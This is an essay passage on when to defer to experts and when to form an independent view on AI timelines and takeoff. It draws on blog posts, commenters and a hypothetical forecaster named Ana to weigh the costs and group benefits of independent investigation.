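Forming a view entirely from scratch would take an absurd amount of work, and nobody recommends it. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* says that for timelines, it would mean ignoring every existing forecast, learning machine learning from the beginning and building a new model of computing power. It also warns that amateurs who reason from first principles often reach conclusions that are logically consistent but practically insane. On takeoff, an amateur might notice that an AI could improve itself and conclude that it must reach superintelligence within days, without asking whether each improvement becomes harder to find.

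The effort can also produce less independence than it seems, because people easily mistake trust in an expert for agreement with the expert's reasons. A commenter on Clarke's post described the opposite mistake, in which a person has a rough model, meets someone cleverer, and replaces the model's answer with that person's number. The new number may be more accurate, but the person no longer has a model to update when new evidence arrives. Keeping the old model alongside the new number avoids this, if the person can keep the two separate.

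In the March 2026 post, the writer at first saw no point in forming an independent view because the chance of being more accurate than Kokotajlo or Cotra seemed tiny. The writer still thought the chance was small but decided this was a bad reason to give up. People who understand the arguments can change their minds when the evidence changes, and they are more likely to do useful work. They also contribute an independent opinion. The quality of averages and prediction markets depends on the independent thinking that goes into them, so a person can improve them even while being less accurate than the experts.

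That benefit goes mostly to other people, while the person who investigates does the work. Ana would probably get a better number by copying a good panel than by spending a month on her own model. If everyone did that, the panel would soon have nothing new to learn from. Benson-Tilsen suggested that one member of a group could investigate a question for the rest, who would then defer to someone they can question directly.

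A commenter on *Dangers of deference* recommended that researchers defer to others about what is worth investigating, but not about the answer. When someone the commenter trusted held a surprising view, the commenter made a note to look into it and did not change their own beliefs. This suits someone with years to study takeoff, but it is little use to an official who has to respond to a proposed law next month.

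Benson-Tilsen called doubting an important belief "a fearsome undertaking", whereas the March 2026 post says that learning enough about timelines surely wouldn't take very long. The two claims are probably about different amounts of learning. Ana could read Christiano's essay on takeoff and Yudkowsky's replies in a weekend, and would then know roughly what each man thinks would count against his view. Testing Davidson's inputs properly could take her months. The weekend's reading wouldn't make her more reliable than the five specialists, but she would have a better idea of which to believe and would know what she was taking on trust.
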